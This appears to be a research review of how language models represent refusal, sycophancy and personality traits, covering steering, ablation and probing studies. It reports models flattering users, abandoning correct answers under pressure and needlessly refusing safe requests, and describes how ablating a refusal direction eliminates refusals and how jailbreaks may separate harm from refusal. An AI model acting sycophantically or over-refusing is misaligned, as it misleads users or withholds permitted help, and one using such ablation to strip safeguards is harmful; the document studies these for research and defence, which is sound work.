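Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal with moral judgment in OLMo-3-7B. At the token just before the reply, the direction separating refusals from answers had a cosine of 0.10 with the direction separating approval from disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this near-right angle as active separation, but the activations at this token effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, where about 29% of random pairs of directions would be even closer to a right angle. The result is evidence against a strong link between refusal and moral judgment, but not evidence that the model actively separates them.

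The same paper has better evidence from interventions. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to 0% but barely changed a moral judgment score (0.73 versus 0.75). Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activation between matched requests, starting with a single harm direction and widening to a three-dimensional moral subspace. Copying more dimensions transferred more of the moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what the harm direction alone produced. About three-quarters of what drove refusal was outside the moral subspace.

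In OLMo, harm is one cause of refusal, and the rest of the model's moral knowledge adds little. The interventions covered only 42 pairs of requests, and a simpler check suggested that refusal in Llama draws on broader moral content.

Harm and refusal also develop at different times. OLMo's moral subspace formed during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and later training only rotated it. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the pretrained model. We would expect the two to develop together if refusal were one end of a harmfulness axis.

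### Is there one kind of refusal?

Separating harm from refusal doesn't settle whether refusal is one thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the average activations for four groups of requests in Gemma 2 9B. If harm and refusal each added a fixed vector, the groups would differ as follows.

| Comparison | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Harm + refusal |
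| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Refusal |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | Refusal |

If harm and refusal were orthogonal and equally long, the directions in the first and last rows would have a cosine of 0.71. The measured value was about 0.10, even though both comparisons subtract answered harmless requests, which should raise the cosine. The last two rows should give the same direction, but their cosine was about 0.28. Noise explains little of this gap, because repeated measurements of the same direction agreed at 0.86 for one and 0.77 for the other.

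Refusing a harmful request and needlessly refusing a safe one therefore look like different states, rather than one refusal feature with or without harm. The direction from the usual contrast (the first row) describes refusal of harmful requests much better than it describes refusal in general.

The paper then compares 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concern requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. For each kind, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless requests from the average on 32 requests the model should decline.

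The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind mostly had cosines of 0.95 or more, so noise can't explain the differences. However, most of the directions used the same pool of harmless requests as a baseline, which may have made them look more alike than they are. The lowest cosine was -0.06, so no two of the 11 kinds had opposite directions.

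### Many ways in, one visible effect

Despite these differences, steering along the directions had similar effects. Strong steering along any of the 11 made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Both rates started at 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of requests that the model did and didn't refuse. The paper compares the directions' similar effects to a single control knob.

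The comparison works best at high strength, where nearly every direction raised refusal to the maximum. At moderate strength, safety directions raised refusal faster than the others. The direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen 7B.

The directions most clearly changed the reason the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to say it was only an AI, and the one from incomplete requests led it to say it didn't understand. The researchers also rewrote the requests used to build a direction so that they invited a different kind of refusal on the same topic. In their examples, steering with the direction rebuilt from these requests changed the model's reason to match, so the directions don't just reflect subject matter.

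Ablation makes the differences between kinds of refusal easier to see. The table shows how often each model still refused after the researchers ablated a single safety direction.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
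| Too ambiguous to answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Gemma had refused all of these requests before the ablation. Llama and Qwen may not have, so their figures don't measure how much refusal dropped. In Gemma, the safety direction was necessary for nearly all refusals of the first two kinds but for only about half to two-thirds of the others. If refusal and compliance were opposite ends of a single axis, ablation should have affected every kind about equally.

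Ablation results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the examples. Two directions for Gemma each came from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in WildGuardMix, but with different filtering. Ablating one turned 1.8% of refusals into answers, while ablating the other turned 75.8%. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

To explain how different directions can have the same effect, the paper examines SAE latents. It ranks them by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the top ten latents for any kind of refusal also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The paper describes a core of latents that all 11 kinds of refusal share, and specialized latents for topics such as drawing requests or harassment.

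The size of this core is uncertain. The paper reports that nearly 900 latents appear in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds in each of three layers. But in each layer, some pairs of kinds share fewer than 800 latents, so the core shared by all 11 must be smaller than 800. Lists this long may also include many latents that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. A moderate shared core would still explain why the directions overlap and why they all raise refusal.

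A shared latent doesn't always have a single meaning. One seemed to represent requests for harmful public messages in the full dataset, but requests for unsupported media when the researchers looked only at refusals about the model's abilities.

### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions using gradient descent, which improves a direction in many small steps, instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that caused refusals when added and, when ablated, prevented refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

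They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Each cone consists of combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λₙbₙ

where the b vectors are orthogonal and no λ is negative. In two dimensions, for example, b₁, b₂ and b₁ + b₂ are all in the cone, but b₁ - b₂ isn't. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though this happened more slowly in larger models.

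Wollschläger and colleagues made the cones one-sided by requiring non-negative weights, because negative weights could work against refusal. As a result, no two directions in a cone can have a negative cosine similarity in any model. The cones show that many directions lead to refusal, but they don't show whether reversing each one leads to a compliance feature or only away from refusal.

The same paper shows that orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, but ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, because later computations mixed them. They then searched for directions that stayed nearly unchanged at every layer when the others were ablated, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these together removed more refusals, and ablating four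 or more removed more than ablating the usual direction alone. This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the angles between the 11 directions, because it measures the effects of an intervention.

### Is harmfulness one direction?

Harmfulness also has several kinds. Researchers tracked the directions for discrimination, drugs, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence through 39 stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. The directions overlapped but remained distinct. Violence and most kinds of crime stayed close together, while privacy violations were consistently the clearest outlier. This arrangement formed early in pretraining and then changed little, apart from a shift when the model learned to follow instructions.

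Some of the overlap probably comes from the method, because each direction came from comparing harmful requests with ordinary instructions from a single dataset. Vocabulary is another problem, as it was with the emotion vectors. The directions separated harmful from harmless requests well even before training, when they could only have reflected which words appeared. Rewording the test requests made the early results worse for some kinds of harm.

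Adding the harmfulness direction to the finished model sometimes made it refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered refusal only modestly from a baseline of about 31%. Refusal had more room to rise than to fall from that baseline, but if harm were its only cause, a strong enough subtraction should have removed most of it. The result fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that harm is only one cause of refusal.

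### Training the two signals to rise together

If jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, training could tie the two together. The method that Chua and colleagues developed, also called HARC, measures the cosine similarity between an activation and each direction. On harmful requests, it penalizes the model if either value is below a set margin. On harmless requests, the penalty is

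max(0, harmfulness) + max(0, refusal)

A harmless request with harm and refusal values of 0.2 and 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.3. Values of -0.2 and -0.1 get no penalty, and neither do values of zero. The method therefore penalizes the presence of harm and refusal in harmless requests, but it doesn't reward their opposites. It applies the same rule while the model writes its reply, in case the model detects the harm only then.

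| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Refusals of safe requests that sound unsafe | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples reduced successful jailbreaks in Llama to 15.7% but raised refusals of safe requests to 23.9%. The coupling may not explain all of the difference, because HARC also penalized changes to the model's normal answers. HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where neither signal was active enough to strengthen. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the coupling fairly easily.

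The training brought the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the layers it targeted, so the angle between them partly depends on how developers train a model. The models also refused fewer safe requests, even though no training signal rewarded a "harmless" or "comply" pole. This suggests that low harmfulness and refusal signals are enough for a model to answer a safe request.

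## Is sycophancy the reverse of candor?

Sycophancy has several possible opposites. The table lists four and how each can fall short of candor when a user shares a business plan and says it is ready for investors.

| Possible opposite | What the model does | How it can fall short of candor |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Rejects the user's view | The plan may really be ready |
| Accuracy | States the facts correctly | Some questions about the plan have no correct answer |
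| Bluntness | Leaves out praise and reassurance | A blunt reply can still endorse a bad plan |
| Indifference to approval | Ignores how the user will react | The model may endorse the plan for another reason, such as not spotting its flaws |

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) comes closer to studying candor by comparing sycophantic answers with "independent" ones in seven kinds of conflict. When a distressed user makes unsupported accusations, for example, the independent answer acknowledges the distress without accepting the accusations.

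What counts as the opposite of sycophancy matters even when measuring behavior. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks, before and after the training that made them assistants. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and another measured how often it agreed with a user's opinion. The third measured flattering habits in personal advice, such as validating users and accepting their assumptions.

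| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with an opinion | Flatters in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Training made all three models better at defending correct answers but more agreeable about opinions and more flattering. If one quantity controlled these behaviors, the scores should have moved together. The comparison is imperfect because the models often wrote incoherent replies before training, which the researchers had to discard.

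### The case for a single axis

A 2023 experiment suggested that sycophancy and honesty share an axis. The blog post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* describes a vector for Llama 2 7B made from 5,000 pairs of texts. In each pair, a user states an opinion, and the model's answer agrees with it in one text and disagrees in the other. Subtracting the vector made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and adding it made the model less truthful. For example, when the vector was added, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you. When the vector was subtracted, it answered that you would be fine.

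The opinion questions had no correct answers, so the vector's effect on truthfulness is surprising. The post concluded that sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts partly share a cause. But the false answers on TruthfulQA are often things people commonly say, so the vector could have made popular answers more likely without representing truth.

A reader asked whether subtracting the vector made the model contradict each user or give everyone the same opinion. With the vector subtracted, the model told a pilot who loved air travel that people should stop flying if they can. That answer fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to pose as an environmentalist and ask the model the same question.

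### Agreeing with true and false claims

A contrast between agreeing and disagreeing doesn't account for whether the user is right. A model's activations might separately record whether its reply agrees with the user and whether the reply is correct.

| User's claim | Model's reply | Activation (agreement, correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | (1,1) |
| False | Agrees | (1,-1) |
| False | Disagrees | (-1,1) |
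| True | Disagrees | (-1,-1) |

The second row is sycophancy. Subtracting the third row from it gives (2,-2), while subtracting the first gives (0,-2). Subtracting the average disagreement from the average agreement gives (2,0). A researcher could call any of these the sycophancy direction, but the last two are orthogonal to each other, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the first.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement (the second row) from genuine agreement (the first). They used nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions and kept only the questions that the model answered reliably when no user had stated a view, so a wrong answer was more likely to reflect deference than ignorance. They also varied whether the reply praised the user. For example, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12=5" counted as both sycophantic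 agreement and praise.

Each behavior's direction is the difference in means between replies with and without it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

The two kinds of agreement can have something in common even though their cosine is 0.07. Let the agreement component in the example have length A and the correctness component length C. Comparing each kind of agreement with the average of the other three rows gives directions proportional to (A,-C) and (A,C). The cosine formula for affirmative and negated statements also applies here, with A and C in place of G and P. A cosine of 0.99 implies that C is about 7% of A, and a cosine of 0.07 implies about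 93%. In this simplified account, the model still represents agreement at layer 25, but by then it represents correctness almost as strongly.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction. They divided the change in the intended behavior by the largest change in either of the other two behaviors, and averaged the ratio over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
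|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

Each direction mostly changed its own behavior, so researchers can control the behaviors separately, but this doesn't rule out a shared agreement component. Adding (1,-1) pushes the model both to agree and to be wrong. These pushes cancel when the claim is true, because agreeing would be correct, and reinforce each other when the claim is false.

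The models also started with almost no sycophantic agreement on these questions, so the researchers could only increase it. They tested reducing it on TruthfulQA questions in which users offered guesses. Subtracting the direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points, from 49.8% of replies, and genuine agreement by 0.2 points, from 5.8%. The relative reductions were about 9% and 3%, a much smaller difference than the percentage-point changes suggest.

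The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to the directions for both kinds of agreement throughout the model, and the researchers could still detect each kind just as well after removing it. A model that stops flattering users may therefore still endorse their mistakes.

### Less sycophancy, but also less agreement with facts

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is probably deferring to the user. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have a stable preference for books.

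Buchan added the usual vector, the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. On topics where Llama had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another.

The sycophancy appeared mainly when the prompt asked the model to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt, Llama agreed with the same opinions only 5% of the time, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. The vector, at half the strength, still cut agreement with facts from 100% to 70%.

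We would expect this from the direction (2,0) in the example, which overlaps equally with sycophantic and genuine agreement. Buchan found that Llama represented the two kinds of agreement in different subspaces, but that the vector overlapped almost equally with both.

Buchan is puzzled that the vector affected opinions so much more than facts, since Llama had agreed with both more than 90% of the time. The model may have been much more certain of the facts. If steering divided the odds of agreement by 150, a 93% chance of agreeing would fall to about 8%, but a 99.99% chance would fall only to about 98.5%. Buchan ran 20 trials per statement, too few to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

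These results come from one model. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to usefully test its side effects. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model steered strongly away from sycophancy. The model's reply about 2+2=4 began with "No", then acknowledged that the statement was a fact. Subtracting a sycophancy vector can therefore make a model less likely to agree, even with true statements, without making it candid.

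### Is accuracy the opposite?

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B factual questions and then challenged its answers. The model changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of questions, and from incorrect to correct on 11%. A model that never changed its answers would avoid those new errors but also miss the corrections, so stubbornness isn't the opposite of sycophancy either.

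The researchers trained probes to distinguish replies in which a model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept the answer. The probes used the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The average cosine between these probes and earlier ones for truthful answers was -0.22, far from the -1 expected of exact opposites. Steering toward truthfulness made Gemma more accurate but didn't stop it from abandoning correct answers. Steering away from sycophancy reduced how often the models abandoned correct answers, from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B.

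Sycophancy and dishonesty may still rely on some of the same model components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked attention heads in twelve models twice, first by how strongly they responded to a user's false belief and then by how strongly they responded to a false statement with no user involved. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error but agree with the user anyway.

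*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct user opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably represent truth rather than the user's opinion. That is a fair criticism of calling them sycophancy heads, but the silencing result still matters because it suggests that resisting a mistaken user depends on an active signal that something is wrong. If so, a model would need that signal to be candid about facts, and removing the push to agree would not be enough.

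Opinions seem to be represented differently from factual errors. Pandey found that agreement on contested questions used many of the same heads as factual errors, but the directions for the two had an absolute cosine below 0.14. Two behaviors can therefore share components of a model without sharing a direction.

### Facts and opinions in different models

Factual and opinion sycophancy also seem to share a direction in some models but not in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), users pushed back after the model had corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on an opinion. Sycophancy meant accepting the claim or endorsing the opinion, so its opposite was correction for factual claims and neutrality for opinions.

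| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | -0.11 |
| Factual probe tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma's two vectors were also about equally effective at steering either kind of sycophancy, while each of Llama's worked much better on its own kind. Steering Llama with both vectors, each at its own strength, reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for one combined vector. Some of this improvement likely came from having two strengths to adjust instead of one. Even so, a shared axis like the one proposed in 2023 seems plausible for Gemma but not for this Llama model.

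Baez and colleagues, like Vennemeyer and colleagues, measured activations after the model had written its reply, so their vectors may partly represent the agreement already in the text rather than whatever led the model to agree. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction in activations from just before the model's second answer. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they seemed to find one with an AUROC of 0.81, but its AUROC was only 0.53 on held-out questions.

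With more data, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a strong signal when one existed. Larger models may have a usable direction, but a vector that separates the examples used to build it is poor evidence that one exists.

### Skeptics and peacekeepers

If sycophancy and skepticism were opposite ends of one axis, making a model play a skeptic should reduce agreement, and making it play a peacekeeper should increase it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate* using existing persona vectors. Each persona vector is the model's average activation when playing a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. The researchers compared these with the standard sycophancy vector, which is built by contrasting agreeing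 and disagreeing answers.

The score was the log-probability of the answer that matched a user's philosophical opinion minus the log-probability of the alternative. Before steering, it was 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B. The table shows how much steering changed it.

| Vector | Change in Gemma's sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Standard vector, subtracted | -0.88 |
| Skeptic | -0.71 |
| Judge | -0.56 |
| Devil's Advocate | -0.52 |
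| Peacekeeper | -0.05 |
| Collaborator | +0.05 |
| Pacifist | +0.10 |

On average, the three doubting personas had 68% of the standard vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The agreeable personas didn't produce a matching increase in agreement. Gemma had room for an increase because it originally chose the agreeing answer only 59.7% of the time. Qwen's results are less informative, partly because it already chose that answer 84% of the time. Also, at the strengths the researchers selected, they were steering Qwen away from two of the agreeable personas, and the third made it repeat itself.

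The persona vectors all had absolute cosines below 0.17 with the standard sycophancy vector, so the doubting personas reduced sycophancy without closely following the reverse of that vector. Refusal is similar in that different directions can produce the same visible behavior.

The role names also did not reliably predict how the vectors behaved. In Gemma, the Judge vector was more similar to Peacekeeper (a cosine of 0.65) than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate, though some of this similarity could come from subtracting the same default activation. At the selected settings, adding the scientist and contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen subtracting them did. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's score by 0.76 on average, compared with about 1.93 for the doubting personas, so general disruption may explain part of the effect.

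A persona that doubts everything would be no more candid than one that agrees with everything, so Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on eight true and eight false claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, its answers contained the correct fact in all 16 cases, including those where the user was right. With the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 answers did and three were unclear. The standard vector also scored 16, so this test doesn't show that personas are more accurate. It also doesn't contradict Buchan's result, because Buchan measured whether the model's answers expressed agreement, not whether they contained the correct fact.

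### Warmth, approval and reasons to agree

In Claude, subtracting happy, loving or calm vectors reduced sycophancy but increased harshness, which made bluntness look like a plausible opposite of sycophancy. Other models don't consistently show this tradeoff. Adding the average of the happy, loving and proud vectors raised sycophancy in both Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Subtracting it made Qwen harsher at high strength but never made Gemma harsh.

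The same experiments tested whether positive emotions increase sycophancy because they include a desire for approval. Researchers averaged vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a compliance vector, which had a cosine of about 0.7 with the positive-emotion vector. The positive-emotion vector still affected sycophancy after they removed its compliance component. But when they removed the positive-emotion component from the compliance vector, adding what remained lowered sycophancy instead of raising it, and the replies stayed warm.

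In Qwen, sycophancy fell only from about 20% to 18%, which is weak evidence for a direction that makes models candid. The result is better evidence that approval-seeking doesn't explain the effect of positive emotions. But the vectors came from stories about characters, so they may represent a character's wish for approval rather than a tendency in the model's own replies.

A model may also have several reasons to agree. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma 2 with personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They ran each persona and a neutral one in 948 situations. From layer 14 onward, probes distinguished the personas perfectly, while a language model that read only the replies identified them 57.8% of the time. Probes were also 96.7% accurate at layer 18 when the situation, rather than a persona prompt, suggested the motive,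 so the differences didn't come only from the prompts' wording.

The three kinds of agreement also had a strong common direction. This could be a general tendency to agree, or it could come partly from the neutral baseline that all three vectors shared. If the motives are separate, indifference to approval would be the opposite of only one of them, so a model with that trait could still agree to avoid an argument.

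## Does subtracting a bad trait produce its good counterpart?

People who subtract a deception vector from a model usually want it to become honest, not just to stop deceiving. Their success depends on whether honesty and deception share an axis, and on what they compared deceptive text with when they made the vector.

### What each geometry predicts

In the two-dimensional example, neutral text is at (0,0), honest text at (1,0) and deceptive text at (0,1). On a single axis, the same texts are at 0, 1 and -1. The table shows what five interventions do to a deceptive text. The deception and honesty vectors are measured from neutral text, and the contrast vector is the deceptive average minus the honest average.

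| Intervention | One axis | Independent traits |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the deception direction | 0, neutral | (0,0), neutral |
| Subtract the deception vector once | 0, neutral | (0,0), neutral |
| Subtract the deception vector twice | 1, honest | (0,-1), not honest and outside the normal range |
| Add the honesty vector once | 0, neutral | (1,1), honest and deceptive |
| Subtract the contrast vector once | 1, honest | (1,0), honest |

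Subtracting the deception vector twice can distinguish the two accounts, because it raises honesty only if the traits are opposite ends of a single axis. Adding the honesty vector can also distinguish them, because it cancels deception if the traits share an axis but leaves both in place if they are independent, as in the misleading salesman.

Most steering studies use contrast vectors, such as the average activation on dishonest text minus the average on honest text. Subtracting this vector produces honesty whether the two traits are opposite ends of a single axis or independent, because subtracting it also adds the honest activation. It can also easily overshoot. If dishonest, neutral and honest text lie at -1, 0 and 1 on a single axis, subtracting the vector from neutral text gives 2, which is past honest text. If the traits are independent and we write them as (honesty, dishonesty), the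 result is (1, -1), while honest text is at (1, 0).

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that multiplication, by contrast, can't create an absent feature because it only scales the component an activation already has. For example, if a neutral text has an honesty component of zero, doubling that component leaves it at zero.

An activation at (0,-1) is outside the normal range, but adding a vector can also push activations out of that range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that random steering vectors almost surely push activations outside the set that natural text produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering in a straight line strays far from a model's natural behavior, while steering along the curve where its activations lie does not. *Why Steering Works*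 (2026) assumes that a model's abilities decline as the push gets larger, in either direction. Damage from strong subtraction therefore supports independence only if an equally strong addition to the same neutral text does less damage.

### Undoing a trait that training added

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) tested subtraction on models that had acquired bad traits. An automated pipeline made a vector from each trait's name and description, using the contrast method described earlier. The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts. Training on one dataset of wrong answers to math questions induced all three traits.

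Subtracting the matching vector after training reversed the changes, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the bad vector during training and removing it afterward instead kept the models well behaved, with little or no loss on MMLU.

Adding evil during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose fitting the training examples requires an evil reading of 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the model's weights until they produce the 1. If the researchers add the 1 themselves, the weights don't need to change, and the reading returns to 0 when they stop adding it.

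Neither method shows whether subtracting evil produces kindness, because both aim to restore the model's original behavior. Canceling what training added should work whether the two traits are bipolar or independent. As with the misalignment direction, a better test would subtract the vector from an ordinary model. Adding too much of the vector during training could also be informative. If the researchers added 2 units when the training examples would have shifted the model by 1, the weights might learn -1 to compensate, and the finished model would show how a negative amount of evil affects behavior.

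### Do the two ends mirror each other?

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted a separate vector for each pole of every Big Five trait and steered a model with each vector. A language model then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed that pole. The table gives three of the five pairs.

| Pole | Subtracted once | No steering | Added once | Added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
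| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Nervous and calm are a poor test of whether subtracting a trait produces its opposite. The unsteered model already scored 96.1 for calm, so subtracting nervousness could hardly have made it calmer. Outgoing and solitary are a better test because both scores had room to rise and fall. But these ratings cover only the trait that was steered, so they don't show whether a model that became less solitary also became more outgoing.

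On a separate personality questionnaire, adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the solitary one raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing vector alone. This seems to show that subtracting a trait produces its opposite. However, the solitary vector came from comparing solitary replies with their opposite, so subtracting it adds some outgoing behavior by construction. The questionnaire also uses a single scale from introverted to extraverted, so any loss of solitude counts as a gain in sociability.

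The opposing poles also had strongly negative cosines, but these are as hard to interpret as the one between honesty and dishonesty in *ORBIT*.

Other researchers trained two small changes to a model's weights for each Big Five trait, an amplifier and a suppressor. They could invert either by multiplying it by -1. In Gemma 3 27B, inverting the neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect on the model's frustration with impossible problems as applying the neuroticism suppressor. In Llama 3.1 8B, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with the suppressor for the same trait.

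The opposition between amplifiers and suppressors is weaker evidence for bipolar traits than it looks, because at least some of it seems to come from the training data. The training examples contrasted replies high in a trait with replies low in it, and rewarded the model for preferring one to the other. In versions of the training without these matched pairs, amplifiers and suppressors no longer lay on opposite sides of the original model along the main directions of variation. The shared baseline probably doesn't explain the opposition, since measuring both changes from the same original model tends to raise their cosine rather than lower it.

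A control trained to leave all five traits unchanged had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often Llama wrongly apologized when users pushed back. Studies that compare a steered or retrained model only with the original could mistake such side effects for a change in the trait.

### Adding a trait damages text sooner than subtracting it

If traits are independent, subtracting one from neutral text should do more damage than adding it, because only subtraction immediately leaves the normal range. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) found the reverse. It steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless), and a language model rated how coherent the replies were. For all six personas in both models, amplifying the persona reduced coherence at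 lower strengths, and more steeply, than suppressing it did.

A balanced axis doesn't predict this either, since equal pushes in either direction should do about equal damage. Izawa and colleagues suggest that amplification moves the model toward replies it rarely writes, while suppression moves it toward ordinary ones. The starting point may also matter, because some of their prompts already asked for the persona, so subtraction had some of the trait to remove before going below zero.

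The ratings may also exaggerate the difference for some personas. The definition of coherence included the absence of hallucinations, so making a model hallucinate would lower its coherence score even if the text were fluent. But this can't easily explain the result for a passionate persona.

In the same experiments, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. A stable MMLU score is therefore not enough to show that steering is harmless.

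Removing the source of a persona did less damage. Izawa and colleagues traced personas mainly to three attention heads in one layer of each model. They prompted Qwen to adopt a persona, then zeroed these heads and a few similar ones in other layers. The persona score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU held steady. This differs from ablating a direction, because zeroing a head removes everything it contributes. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose a persona without being pushed toward an opposite.

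Adding a vector for a good trait, such as honesty, also works only up to a certain strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added vectors for 50 behaviors to Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, each behavior became more pronounced at low strengths, then faded at higher ones as the text deteriorated. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model to show the behavior instead.

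The results also varied by type of behavior. Steering was slightly better than prompting the same model at eliciting personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9) but much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 versus 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. If so, adding an honesty vector might make a model more likely to admit its mistakes without helping it detect them.

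### When subtracting a trait increases it

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports that some vectors detect a trait well but suppress it when added. Subtracting one of these vectors increases the trait.

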